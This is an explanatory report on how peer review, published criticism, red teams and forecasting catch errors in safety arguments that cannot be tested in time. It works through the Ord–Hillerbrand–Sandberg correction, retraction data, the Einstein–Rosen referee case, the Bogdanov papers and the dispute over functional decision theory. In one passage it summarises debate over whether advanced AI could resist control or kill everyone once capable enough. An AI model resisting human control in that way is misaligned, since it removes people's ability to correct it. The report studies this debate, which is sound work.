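# How Public Criticism, Peer Review, Red Teams and Prediction Markets Catch Errors in Untestable Safety Arguments

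## Safety arguments that no experiment can settle in time

Governments, laboratories and companies sometimes have to decide whether to do something that, on some accounts, could kill a very large number of people. They cannot measure the risk by trying it hundreds of times first, so they rely on an argument, a chain of premises, models and calculations that ends in a claim such as "the chance of catastrophe is below one in a billion". An *untestable argument* is one whose conclusion nobody can check against outcomes before people must act on it. In ordinary engineering, experience eventually exposes a bad calculation. If a bridge sags, for example, the next designer can correct the error. Experience does not expose the errors in an untestable argument in time, so the argument's quality depends on people reading it and finding them.

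Delaying the decision does not remove the difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares their position to that of the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*. The engineers also lacked large statistical trials and had only rough, contested probabilities based on expert judgement. There is no alternative to using such estimates when "doing nothing" is itself one of the options.

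### Three ways of being untestable

Some claims are untestable in principle. Light has had only a finite time to travel since the Big Bang, so nobody on Earth can observe some regions of space. Some cosmologists think that conditions there, perhaps even the local laws of physics, are very different, an idea called the cosmological multiverse. Carroll (2018), in *Beyond Falsifiability*, ranks theories on five levels, from those that no conceivable observation could contradict up to those that a feasible experiment could refute. He puts the general multiverse idea on the second level, because we can imagine the test but never carry it out. He adds that the idea might still be true, and that particular versions of it predict circular marks in the oldest light in the sky, which cosmologists have looked for. No public decision depends on the multiverse, but a safety argument can contain a premise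 that is untestable in the same way.

Physicists often defend such theories as testable in principle. *Fundamental Theories and Epistemic Shifts* (2017) asks whether that should be enough, and for somebody with a deadline it isn't. Carroll's third level includes tests that would need a particle accelerator the size of the galaxy, which are no more useful to a decision maker than no test at all.

Other claims can be tested only by the catastrophe itself. The standard example comes from AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work after it, on the first try. In *Unfalsifiable stories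 of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that a theory with predictions only about future superintelligent systems is "functionally unfalsifiable". The objection has some force, but if the gap exists, the claim that such a system will be safe can't be decisively tested beforehand either.

The remaining claims can be tested only after the decision has been made. In April 2024, three scientists at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published an estimate in *Nature* of the damage that climate change will do to the world economy. Its projections ran to 2100, so testing them will take decades. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a forum of central bankers and financial supervisors, could not wait that long and updated its scenarios on the basis of the paper, according to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*.

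An argument whose conclusion can't be tested may still have steps that can be. For example, if a model of rare disasters also predicts how often smaller, more common ones occur, reviewers can compare that prediction with the historical record.

### What a calculated risk leaves out

Suppose that a report's authors put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. What probability should a reader assign to it? Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, answer that it should usually be higher, because the authors may have made a mistake. Let X stand for "the catastrophe occurs" and A for "the argument is sound". The reader wants P(X). The authors can supply only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe *given* that their argument holds. The two are related by a formula that follows from the axioms of probability:

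$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A)$$

The second term is the one that the report omits. It multiplies the chance that the argument is flawed by the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed. (An argument can allow for the failure of one of its parts, but it cannot fully allow for its own failure. That takes a further argument, which may be flawed in its turn.)

In their worked example the argument looks very solid, and the reader gives it a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. The reader also thinks the catastrophe unlikely even if the argument fails, and puts that at one in a thousand as well. Then

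$$P(X) = 0.999 \times 10^{-9} + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 1.001 \times 10^{-6}$$

which is just over one in a million, a thousand times the authors' figure. Nearly all of the risk now sits in the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, the likely explanation would be a flaw in the argument and not a one in a billion accident.

Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, restates the idea without the algebra. A person should have less confidence in a conclusion than the model yields, because the model itself may be bad. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, applies the point to law and warns courts that a very small computed probability means little when the chance of an error in the calculation is many times larger.

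The formula also shows why criticism is valuable. Refining the calculation until one in a billion becomes one in a trillion leaves the total at about one in a million. But if critics examine the argument thoroughly enough to cut the chance of a surviving flaw from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand, the total falls to about one in ten million.

The thousandfold increase depends on two numbers that Ord and colleagues picked for illustration, and they acknowledge that P(X|¬A) is the harder one to estimate. Its value matters a great deal, because a flaw in a safety argument only removes one reason for thinking the disaster improbable, and the reader must then rely on the others. If those are good enough to put P(X|¬A) at one in a million, the total probability in the example is about two in a billion, only double the safety argument's original figure.

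Ord and colleagues consider several objections. One is that extra uncertainty could lower the risk as easily as raise it. That is true in general, but when the initial estimate is one in a billion, almost every alternative is higher. (By the same reasoning, extra uncertainty lowers an estimate that is extremely close to certainty and barely changes one in the middle, so a risk of 10% might become 10.001%.) Another objection is that some chance of a flaw always remains, so no argument could ever reassure anybody. They reply that a second, independent argument reduces that chance. If two arguments each fail one time in a thousand and are independent, both will fail one time in a million, but arguments by the same people from the same data are unlikely to be fully independent.

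A third objection is that the formula forbids everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. *Big Bang, Low Bar* discusses this as Pascal's mugging, in which a large enough claimed harm seems to dictate what we do, however tiny its probability. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. *Big Bang, Low Bar* relies instead on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm. Both answers depend on human judgement about which mechanisms are plausible, and critics and authors can disagree about that.

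Ord and colleagues acknowledge that their own argument might be wrong, and they include that doubt in their calculation. If there is a 90% chance that readers should take the original estimate of one in a billion at face value, and a 10% chance that the correction to one in a million is right, the combined estimate is about one in ten million, still a hundred times the original.

### How often arguments are flawed

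To estimate P(¬A), Ord and colleagues used retractions, the formal withdrawal of published papers. They cite a 2007 study of MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical articles, which found a raw rate of 6.3 retractions per 100,000 papers. Using a statistical model, the study estimated that the rate would be between one in a thousand and one in a hundred if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. That would make the worked example's figure of one in a thousand rather optimistic.

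The retraction rate can be treated as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, because a journal retracts a paper only if the flaw is more than trivial and somebody notices it. Many flawed arguments never meet both conditions.

Raw retraction rates have since risen a good deal. *Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* counts 14,717 retractions among the 24.5 million papers that PubMed indexed between 1999 and 2022, or 6.0 per 10,000, roughly ten times the MEDLINE figure. Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, find that journals and conferences have retracted 0.12% of the papers published in 2021, about twenty times the MEDLINE figure, and that the rate doubles about every 5.6 years. A retraction rate rises both when papers get worse and when readers look harder,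 so the increase alone does not show that arguments have become twenty times worse.

The bound also depends on how many retractions are due to fraud, which Ord and colleagues set aside. That seemed safe because a study they cited attributed 62% of retractions between 1982 and 2002 to honest error. But Venturini and colleagues cite later, large studies in which misconduct accounts for most biomedical retractions, and *Characteristics of retracted biomedical research papers from Latin American institutions* attributes only 21.5% of 181 retractions to error, against 63% to misconduct. If that share held everywhere, which is far from certain, retractions for honest error would come to about one paper in 4,000. This would still be a lower bound, but a weaker one than the headline rate suggests.

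Looking for mistakes directly gives a far higher figure. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to search 2,500 published AI papers for objective mistakes such as wrong formulas and miscalculations. The model flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake in 24% of the papers from the conference ICLR, 31% of those from NeurIPS and 36% of those from the journal TMLR. Bianchi and colleagues count a mistake as substantive if it could change a result or confuse a typical reader in a way that isn't obvious, so these percentages don't show how many conclusions are false. The chance that a randomly chosen paper has a flaw that matters could therefore be anywhere from well under one in a thousand to perhaps one in ten. For risk assessments in particular, Ord and colleagues found no reliable statistics on calculation errors.

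### Kinds of error

An argument can fail in different places, and a critic who is good at one may be useless at another. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its background theory, the model built from that theory, and the calculations done on the model. With T, M and C for "the theory is adequate", "the model is adequate" and "the calculations are correct", the chance that the whole argument is sound becomes

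$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C)$$

They write "adequate" instead of "true" because a false theory can be good enough for the job. Newtonian mechanics, for example, works for many purposes, but not for electron orbitals.

A *calculation error* is a wrong step in a derivation, proof or computation, taking the model as given. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because software from Lockheed Martin used imperial units where NASA's software expected metric ones. Ord and colleagues cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding and transcription. The risk grows with the number of steps. If each step has a one in ten thousand chance of error, an argument of thirty steps has about a 0.3% chance of containing at least one error.

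A *model error* leaves out or misstates something that matters to the conclusion. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model neglected lithium-7's role in the reaction, although they understood the theory well. In economics, Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner point out in *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages*, a working paper of November 2026, that projections of climate damage typically shift every day's temperature by the average annual warming and so ignore differences between seasons. They estimate that accounting for these differences lowers annual growth at midcentury by a further 0.052 percentage points.

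A *theory error* is a fault in the background theory itself. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. He did not allow for heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered. The same omission today would be a model error, since any geophysicist could point it out. Critics who accept a paper's background theory can check the model against it, but they will struggle to notice what the theory lacks.

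An argument can also rest on a *hidden premise*, an assumption that the conclusion needs but the argument does not state. For example, a projection that applies the past effect of hot days on economic growth to midcentury depends on the premise that economies will still react to heat in the same way. Readers can dispute this premise if it is stated, but otherwise they can check every line, find nothing wrong and miss the weak point. Some evidence suggests that gaps are especially hard to see. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had a set of AI reviewers check them. Seven errors went undetected by every system, and Litvak had made all seven by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. Deleted details differ somewhat from unstated assumptions, but in both cases the reviewer has to notice something that isn't on the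 page.

None of these should be confused with a *contested premise*, which is stated openly and on which informed people disagree. One example is Yudkowsky and Soares's premise of a sharp gap. Barnett and colleagues reply that AIs will pass through a long middle period in which they can resist control in some circumstances and not others, and that developers will use this period to observe problems and fix them. Yudkowsky and Soares had already answered a similar point with an analogy about dragons: if you enslave them while they are young, it makes little difference whether they grow up quickly or slowly. Neither side has made a slip that the other could simply correct, like a wrong sign in an equation, which people have to accept once it is pointed out, whatever they believe about the world. Readers who disagree about a contested premise reach different values of P(A), and a critic who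 reports the premise as an error has neither found a mistake nor exactly raised a false alarm.

### Detection and uptake

*Detection* means that somebody identifies an error and can say what it is. It can occur without *uptake*, which means that the authors, the published record and the users of the argument change in response.

The Potsdam climate study shows how the two come apart. Bearpark and co-authors showed in *Nature* that the economic data for Uzbekistan were wrong and that correcting them cut the projected damages for 2100 by about two thirds, according to a critic of the central banks' scenarios in remarks published by AEI, an American think tank. The Potsdam scientists amended their analysis in August 2025, and the retraction followed on 3 December, as Bloomberg's *Climate Study Widely Used by Central Banks Retracted Over Errors* (2025) reported. They told Retraction Watch, a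 site that tracks withdrawn papers, that they "broadly agree with the issues raised". So detection took up to sixteen months and the formal record about four more, with authors who cooperated. Meanwhile the central bankers' network had already built the estimate into its scenarios. (The flawed figure, incidentally, was too high. Errors in arguments about risk do not all lean towards reassurance.)

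The people who use a paper are often slower than its authors to respond to errors in it. *The continued citation of retracted publications in dentistry* found that other researchers went on citing 84 of 136 retracted papers after the retraction, though some may have done so to criticise them. A 2026 study by Studd and colleagues, covered in Retraction Watch's *Just over 400 U.S. patents contain citations to retracted scientific papers*, compared 151 papers that had received a retraction or another editorial notice with control papers and found that the notices did not change citation rates.

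Five measures make it possible to compare one channel of criticism with another:

- **Share of errors found:** the errors that critics detect, divided by the errors that are there. The checker that Bianchi and colleagues built found 60% of 90 errors they had planted.
- **Delay:** the time from the argument's appearance to detection. If the decision comes first, a perfect criticism is no use to it.
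- **False alarms:** reported errors that turn out not to be errors. In the sample that Bianchi and colleagues checked by hand, these were 53 of 316.
- **Cost:** money and expert hours, including the hours that authors spend answering false alarms.
- **Uptake:** whether authors, record and users change.

### The channels of criticism

- **Formal peer review:** an editor asks referees, experts in the field, to judge a manuscript before publication, although controlled studies cited in *FLAWS* (2025) show that referees can miss major errors and still recommend acceptance.
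- **Published comments:** other researchers send a journal a criticism or a counterexample after the paper has appeared.
- **Preprint criticism:** authors post a paper publicly before or without peer review, and anyone who reads it may reply.
- **Forums and blogs:** readers argue with a claim in public, often within hours and with no editor in between.
- **Red-team reviews:** somebody commissions people whose assigned task is to find what is wrong with the argument, an arrangement that Ord and colleagues recommend in the form of two opposed teams.
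- **Prediction markets and forecasting panels:** participants bet on a claim or put a probability on it, and a market pays out according to its *resolution*, the event or ruling that settles the question.
- **Automated review:** a language model searches the text for mistakes or a proof checker verifies a formal derivation, and the AI conference AAAI 2026 put model-written reviews alongside human ones.

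### Errors that leave no case

Most of what people believe about these channels comes from case histories, which are a biased sample because they include only errors that somebody found. They can show that a channel sometimes works but not how often it fails. The average time to detection is biased too, because it leaves out errors not yet found. Similarly, Venturini and colleagues stop their count at papers from 2021 because about half of all retractions take two years or more.

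The sample also favours public channels. A blogger who catches a mistake leaves a dated page with a comment thread, but when a referee catches it and the authors quietly fix it, outsiders see only a correct paper.

A worse difficulty for untestable arguments is that many of the famous errors were discovered only when something went wrong. NASA learned of the unit error when it lost the spacecraft, and the designers of Castle Bravo learned about lithium-7 from the explosion. Johnson describes a similar case, in which a magnet for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, blew apart during a test in 2007. The director of the laboratory that built it said that its engineers and four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 had all missed "some very simple balance of forces". Without the test, the four favourable reviews would have stood and the error would not have become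 a known case.

Planted errors are a partial remedy because the experimenter knows how many there are and can measure the fraction caught, which anecdotes cannot show. In Litvak's experiment, the best single system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. But Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a reviewer that objected to every sentence would score very well. No one knows, either, how closely planted errors resemble the ones that authors make without noticing.

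## Formal peer review before publication

People who have to rely on a safety argument often want to know whether it has passed peer review. How much a pass should reassure them depends on what the referees do with the paper and what happens after they find a problem.

### What happens to a manuscript

Journals differ in the details, but the usual procedure goes like this:

1. An editor reads the submission and decides whether it deserves a full review. If the editor turns it down at this stage, authors call it a desk rejection.
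2. The editor asks referees, typically two or three, to judge the paper.
3. Each referee reads the paper alone and writes a report. The authors do not learn who the referees are, and under "double-blind" review the referees do not learn who the authors are either.
4. The editor sends the reports to the authors, who may revise the paper and answer the criticisms. The referees often read the new version too.
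5. The editor accepts or rejects the paper. The referees only give advice, and outsiders usually never see it.

Confidentiality lets a junior researcher criticise a famous one without fear of reprisal, but it also protects referees who write careless reports. Readers of the published paper can't tell whether it was reviewed carefully.

A rejection is also usually private, so the authors can send the same paper to another journal, whose editor won't know about it. If each journal has a one in five chance of wrongly accepting a particular bad paper, and the journals' mistakes are independent, authors who try up to five journals in turn have about a two in three chance of getting it accepted. Publication in a peer-reviewed journal is therefore weaker evidence that a paper is sound than knowing that the first referees who read it found nothing wrong.

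### How many planted errors referees find

In the best-known test of what referees miss, published in 2008, Schroter and colleagues sent 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal, papers into which they had deliberately inserted nine major errors each. The reviewers found a mean of roughly 2.6 to 3 errors per paper, so a typical reviewer missed at least two thirds. Short training improved detection only slightly.

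An editor normally has reports from more than one referee. If each referee has a 30% chance of catching any given error, and the referees are independent, two of them will catch about half of the errors and three will catch about two thirds. Real referees probably catch somewhat fewer, because they tend to notice the same easy mistakes.

A referee's chance of catching an error depends heavily on how many the paper contains. On the same assumptions, a single referee has a 96% chance of catching at least one of nine errors, which may be all an editor needs to reject the paper, but only a 30% chance of catching the error in a paper with one serious flaw. Careful authors produce papers of the second kind, and hopefully people who write safety arguments do too.

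In the worked example from Ord and colleagues, clean reports from two such referees would halve the chance of a flaw, lowering the total risk from about one in a million to about one in two million. That reduction is worth having, but the risk would still be far higher than the one in a billion calculated in the safety argument.

These percentages don't transfer directly to theoretical work. Reports of medical trials follow a standard pattern, so a referee can check specific points, such as whether the researchers assigned patients to treatments at random. A theoretical paper has no such checklist, and its referee may have to redo a derivation to find out whether a step is wrong. This takes much longer, although a referee who finds a mistake can often prove that it is one. The count of errors may also understate what the medical referees noticed, since someone who has found two fatal problems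 has little reason to list the other seven.

The trial shows that competent people reading in good faith can miss most of the serious problems in a paper, but not what share they would miss in a proof or a model of catastrophic risk. It is even weaker evidence about hidden premises, because researchers can't plant one by altering a sentence in the methods section. For theoretical work, the evidence is mostly case histories, which are prone to bias.

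### Einstein, Rosen and the referee

In 1936 no instrument could detect a gravitational wave, a ripple in spacetime that Einstein's general theory of relativity seemed to predict. (Detectors first recorded one in 2015.) Physicists could determine only by argument whether the theory really predicted such waves. Most thought it did, but that year Einstein wrote to his friend Max Born that he and a young collaborator, Nathan Rosen, had reached "the interesting result that gravitational waves do not exist". They submitted a paper on the result to the *Physical Review*.

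In *Einstein Versus the Physical Review*, Kennefick (2005) uses letters and the journal's logbook to reconstruct what followed. The paper arrived on 1 June. The editor, John Tate, held it until 6 July, then sent it to Howard Percy Robertson, a Princeton cosmologist who was on holiday in Idaho. Robertson returned it on 17 July with ten pages of comments. He told Tate that he had gone over the paper "with a fine-tooth comb" and couldn't see that Einstein and Rosen had established their case. Tate forwarded the comments to Einstein on 23 July and said he would be glad to have his reaction.

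Einstein replied four days later, withdrawing the paper and complaining that he had "not authorized you to show it to specialists before it is printed". He saw no reason to address the "in any case erroneous" comments of an anonymous expert. Kennefick suspects that he had barely glanced at them. This may have been Einstein's only real encounter with anonymous review. The leading German physics journal of his early career had rejected no more than five or ten per cent of submissions.

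The comments were right. A *coordinate singularity* is a place where the labels for points break down although nothing is wrong with the space itself. All the lines of longitude meet at the North Pole, so the pole has no definite longitude, but a person standing there would notice nothing odd. Einstein and Rosen had looked for an exact description of a plane wave, one whose fronts are flat and infinitely wide, and found that their formulas always had a singularity somewhere. According to Kennefick, they mistook this harmless effect for a physical defect and concluded that the waves were impossible. Robertson pointed out that cylindrical coordinates resolved the problem. These locate a point by its distance from an axis, its angle around the axis and its position along it. The singularity then lay on the axis, where one would expect the source of the waves to be. Interpreted this way, the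 equations describe cylindrical gravitational waves, so the paper came close to proving the opposite of what it claimed.

Blum (2022), in *Einstein's second-biggest blunder*, argues that the original mistake was more mundane. The manuscript is lost, so he worked backwards from Robertson's report. Einstein and Rosen described the geometry of spacetime by

$$ds^2 = A(dt^2 - dx^2) - B\,dy^2 - C\,dz^2$$

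where A, B and C depend only on the time t and on x, the direction in which the wave travels. To simplify the equations they then, on Blum's reconstruction, replaced x with a new coordinate defined by

$$a\bar{x} = \sqrt{BC}$$

where a is a constant. Flat, empty spacetime is just a gravitational wave of zero height, so the method ought to cover it. But if x, y and z are ordinary Cartesian coordinates, flat spacetime has A = B = C = 1. The new coordinate then has the same value everywhere and can't distinguish one point from another. If x is instead the distance from an axis and y the angle around it, flat spacetime has B = x² and C = 1. The square root is then x, so with a = 1 the new coordinate is simply the old one and the problem disappears.

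If Blum is right, this was a calculation error with an easy repair. He distinguishes it from a mistake in a paper that Rosen published alone in 1937, which again argued that plane waves do not exist. Rosen required a single coordinate system to cover all of spacetime without any singularity. The physics does not require this, and it worked much like a hidden premise. Bondi, Pirani and Robinson pointed out the mistake in 1959, 22 years later, whereas a good referee had found the bad coordinate change in the earlier paper within eleven days of being sent it. One pair of cases proves little, but the difference is in the expected direction, since a referee can catch a bad step by working through it, while an unnecessary requirement can look like common sense to a whole field.

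Peer review detected the errors about as well as it could have, but Einstein sent the paper unchanged to the *Journal of the Franklin Institute*, which accepted it. Robertson later complained to Tate that Einstein had not even corrected the one or two numerical slips the report had pointed out.

A friendship rescued the paper. Robertson returned to Princeton in August and befriended Einstein's new assistant, Leopold Infeld. Probably in early October, the two went through Infeld's version of the argument and found an error. When Infeld told Einstein, Einstein replied that he had found a mistake in his own proof the night before, which Blum thinks very plausible. Einstein was due to lecture on the proof the next day and had to lecture on its failure instead. He had no replacement for it until Robertson suggested cylindrical coordinates, as he already had in the report. On 13 November Einstein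 wrote to the Franklin Institute's editor to explain why the paper needed "fundamental" changes, and the corrected version appeared early in 1937.

That letter came about four months after Robertson's report. If Robertson had worked at another university, it might well have come later, or Einstein might have published a retraction instead of a correction. The way Robertson wrote the report may have added to the delay. Blum notes that it mentions the central mistake only briefly, among remarks on typographical errors, missing references and the history of the subject.

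Robertson had also given Tate the option of publishing the paper as it stood, since it would be "certain to give rise to a lot of work" on gravitational waves. That is a reasonable policy for a journal whose readers have decades to sort out a mistake, but someone relying on a safety argument would want the referee to be much stricter.

### The Bogdanov papers

Robertson had the time and knowledge to check every line, but the Bogdanov affair shows what can happen when referees lack either. In 2001 and 2002, several physics journals published papers by the brothers Igor and Grichka Bogdanov (also spelled Bogdanoff), French television presenters with doctorates from the University of Burgundy. The papers dealt with the state of the universe at the Big Bang, one of the hardest subjects in physics to test by experiment.

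The mathematical physicist John Baez, who works on one of the theories the brothers invoked, found their papers to be gibberish. *The Bogdanoff Affair* (Baez, 2010) describes one paper's claim that classical mechanics cannot satisfactorily explain Foucault's pendulum, whose plane of swing turns slowly as the Earth rotates. Calculating that motion is a standard textbook exercise. The paper also concluded that the plane of swing is aligned with the Big Bang, but the Big Bang happened everywhere, so a pendulum has no particular place to line up with.

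Baez obtained the referees' reports on three of the papers and describes them in *The Bogdanov Affair* (Baez, 2004). Two of the reports mainly summarised the paper and corrected spelling, typing errors and style. One of these, for the journal *Classical and Quantum Gravity*, also demanded many clarifications, but the referee seems to have assumed that the paper contained a sensible idea and that the authors only needed to express it better.

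Eli Hawkins, who refereed a Bogdanov paper for *Journal of Physics A*, asked what its main result meant. The paper claimed that spacetime at the smallest scale is in thermal equilibrium and that this equilibrium should be a "KMS state". Hawkins pointed out that the KMS condition is simply the definition of thermal equilibrium for a quantum system, so the claim "almost goes without saying". The hard part would have been identifying the quantum system to which the condition applies, which the paper didn't do. He wrote of the later sections that "it is difficult to say where one error ends and the next begins", and recommended that no journal publish the paper.

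To reach this verdict, Hawkins needed only to know what a KMS state was and to be willing to say that a paper made no sense. Some experts were less willing. The physicist Roman Jackiw, who had examined Igor's thesis, told the *New York Times* that it contained many things he didn't understand, but that the ideas "could possibly make sense". Referees who give authors the benefit of the doubt sometimes save an original paper that looks strange, but with these papers they let nonsense through. Editors at the other journals had neither Hawkins's report nor anything like it.

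The public exposure began with an accusation that seems to have been false. On 22 October 2002 physicists started forwarding an email from Max Niedermaier, who reported that the brothers had published meaningless papers as a deliberate hoax. The next day Baez posted an article about it to sci.physics.research, a discussion group on Usenet, an early network of internet forums. By 24 October a *New York Times* journalist was asking the brothers whether they had been joking. They denied it indignantly, and Niedermaier apologised. He had also got some details of their doctorates wrong. But readers who had gone to the papers because of the accusation could see that the physics made no sense. The brothers defended their work in the discussion, which trailed off into arguments about their use of basic mathematical terms.

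*Classical and Quantum Gravity* responded in about ten days. Its statement said that two independent experts had reviewed the paper, that refereeing "cannot be 100% effective" and that the paper did not meet the journal's standards. It also disclosed that the editorial board had known of the problem since April 2002 and had agreed in September that the journal should not have published the paper. The board had therefore known for six months before the email and the Usenet thread, but it did not tell readers until they started writing in.

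Even then the journal did not withdraw the paper. It said that it had improved its review process and that readers could submit formal comments on mistakes in published work. *Annals of Physics* had published another of the papers. Its new editor in chief, Frank Wilczek, said that standards had slipped during his predecessor's illness and that editorial board members would now do most of the reviewing. Both journals seem to have been more willing to change their procedures than to change the published record.

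This shows that two referees can accept a paper that contains no argument. It has little bearing on arguments that are coherent but wrong, which are more dangerous for somebody deciding about a catastrophic risk.

### A refereed dispute about decision theory

Physicists were eventually able to agree about Einstein's coordinates. Philosophers have fewer agreed points against which to check an argument, and several arguments about advanced AI are philosophical. The peer review of "Functional Decision Theory", a paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is unusually well documented. Decision theory asks which choice is rational for someone with given beliefs and aims. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal. He doesn't normally publish his objections to papers he referees, but after the editors rejected this one, he published them, lightly edited, in *On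 Functional Decision Theory*.

One of his examples is a version of Newcomb's problem. A woman faces two transparent boxes. The left one holds $1,000. The right one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the right one. Earlier, a very reliable predictor forecast her choice and put the million in the right box only if the forecast was that she would take that box alone. Her possible winnings are:

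| | She takes both | She takes only the right box |
|---|---|---|
| Right box is full | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Right box is empty | $1,000 | $0 |

According to causal decision theory, the standard view that Schwarz defends, she should compare what would happen if she made each choice. The boxes are already filled, so taking both leaves her $1,000 better off whatever she sees.

Functional decision theory (FDT) tells her to ask a different question: what would happen if FDT itself recommended each choice? The predictor would have foreseen the recommendation. Suppose, for illustration, that the predictor is right 99% of the time. If FDT recommends taking only the right box, those who follow it can expect

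$$0.99 \times \$1{,}000{,}000 = \$990{,}000$$

and if it recommends taking both, they can expect

$$0.99 \times \$1{,}000 + 0.01 \times \$1{,}001{,}000 = \$11{,}000$$

So FDT recommends taking only the right box, although she can see the $1,000 she is leaving behind. In Schwarz's version, it recommends this even when she can see that the right box is empty.

Schwarz calls such recommendations "insane", but concedes that this is a weak objection, because Yudkowsky and Soares find the opposite choice irrational and neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. In this report's terms, his judgment is a contested premise. He also says that being unconvinced by a paper is no reason to reject it, since he finds few published papers convincing.

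Several of his other complaints do name errors, or at least claims that somebody could check:

- **Two questions run together.** In much of the paper, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote as if "what would happen if she took one box?" and "what would happen if FDT recommended taking one box?" were the same question. If the right box is empty, the natural answer to the former is that she would get nothing. Schwarz proposed a repair, which was to drop the claims about what would happen if she acted and keep only those about what FDT recommends.
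- **A theorem that may not carry over.** They claimed that they could adapt a result by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives the rule of maximising expected utility from simpler conditions on preferences. Schwarz replied that FDT appears to violate conditions in the theorem's opening lines. A proof would settle the matter.
- **Misdescribed rivals.** They said that evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it would be evidence for, requires people to do whatever they are certain they will do. Schwarz could find no good reason to think so.
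- **Missing predecessors.** The paper did not mention two similar theories, by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier.

Another objection is harder to classify. FDT is a fixed procedure, so what it recommends in a given problem is a mathematical fact. If it recommends one box, then "FDT recommends two boxes" is a mathematical falsehood, and in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, including that the right box is empty and that it contains a million. Yudkowsky and Soares had not made a slip or hidden a premise, because they had flagged the lack of a method for such suppositions as the main open question for their theory. But the gap affects even apparently simple arithmetic such as the $11,000 figure above, which depends on knowing what would be true if a mathematical fact were different. The theory has no general rule for working that out.

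Schwarz also attacked the claim that FDT "outperforms" its rivals. People who follow FDT may do better over a lifetime, since a blackmailer who expects them to refuse will often leave them alone. But once they are standing in front of the boxes or holding a blackmail letter, they would do better by following causal decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares restricted their claim to "fair" problems, and Schwarz answered that they had no independent definition of fairness that favoured FDT. The word "outperforms" was therefore unclear. Yudkowsky and Soares could correct that in a revision, but they and Schwarz would still disagree about which measure of performance is right.

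The replies support this. One commenter argued that if the predictor is perfect, the situations in which FDT does worse can't arise, and that if it is nearly perfect, they are rare enough for FDT to come out ahead. Schwarz answered that he had meant an imperfect predictor. He agreed that purely selfish followers of FDT often do better on average, but he preferred to compare theories across many decision problems, regardless of how people came to face them. He added that he couldn't prove his test was better. Another reply, on the forum LessWrong, argued that a person facing blackmail might be only a hypothetical version whom the blackmailer is imagining to predict what the real person will do. Schwarz said he was sure he was real and saw no argument for why the point should matter to a rational choice.

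In September 2019 the philosopher William MacAskill posted a further critique on LessWrong. In his main example, a person must choose between a box that contains a bomb and an empty box that costs $100. A predictor with a tiny error rate put the bomb there because she expected the person to take the other box, and she left a note saying so. FDT recommends taking the box with the bomb, because people disposed to choose that box will almost never find a bomb in it. The example makes Schwarz's point more vivid but no easier to prove, and defenders of FDT can accept the recommendation. MacAskill's other main objection is that FDT requires a fact about whether two physical processes, such as a person and a predictor's simulation of that person, carry out the same procedure, and he doubts that there is one. This objection identifies a premise on which every application of the theory depends, whereas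 the bomb example mostly shows who finds the theory's conclusions tolerable.

Peer review produced a detailed list of faults, with a suggested repair for at least one of them. Schwarz recommended that the authors revise the paper heavily and resubmit it, but the editors rejected it because it still had serious problems after one round of revision. Schwarz mentions that highly ranked philosophy journals accept under 5% of submissions. At that rate, rejection is weak evidence that an argument is wrong, and outsiders would have learned little else if Schwarz had kept his report private.

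### The Alignment Journal

Few arguments about AI alignment have had a referee like Schwarz. According to the people running the Alignment Journal, a new venue with philanthropic funding, researchers post many of these arguments on forums or as preprints, where the most popular may get close scrutiny and the others often get no expert review. In *The Alignment Journal*, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced on 22 October that the journal was open for submissions.

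The Alignment Journal covers theory in a broad sense. It seeks claims that would still matter if any particular AI model, dataset or benchmark were deleted, including theorems, formal frameworks and "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". It also solicits negative results, such as counterexamples to claimed guarantees and refutations of published papers, which would give critics a formal outlet.

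Accepted papers must offer insight and be valuable to at least some alignment researchers, but the most important criterion here is correctness. Calculations must be accurate, proofs true and arguments sound, and authors must display caveats as prominently as their seriousness deserves, in the abstract if necessary. This standard is clear for proofs but much less clear for conceptual arguments, as the dispute over FDT suggests. If a referee thinks a premise is false and the authors think it is obvious, the editor cannot use the requirement that arguments be sound to decide between them.

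Several of the journal's plans address weaknesses that the older cases exposed:

- **Public listing.** The journal announces a paper once it has survived the editors' first look, and researchers can nominate themselves to review it. If the paper never appears, people can infer that the journal rejected it or that the authors withdrew it. That would make it harder to try one journal after another unnoticed.
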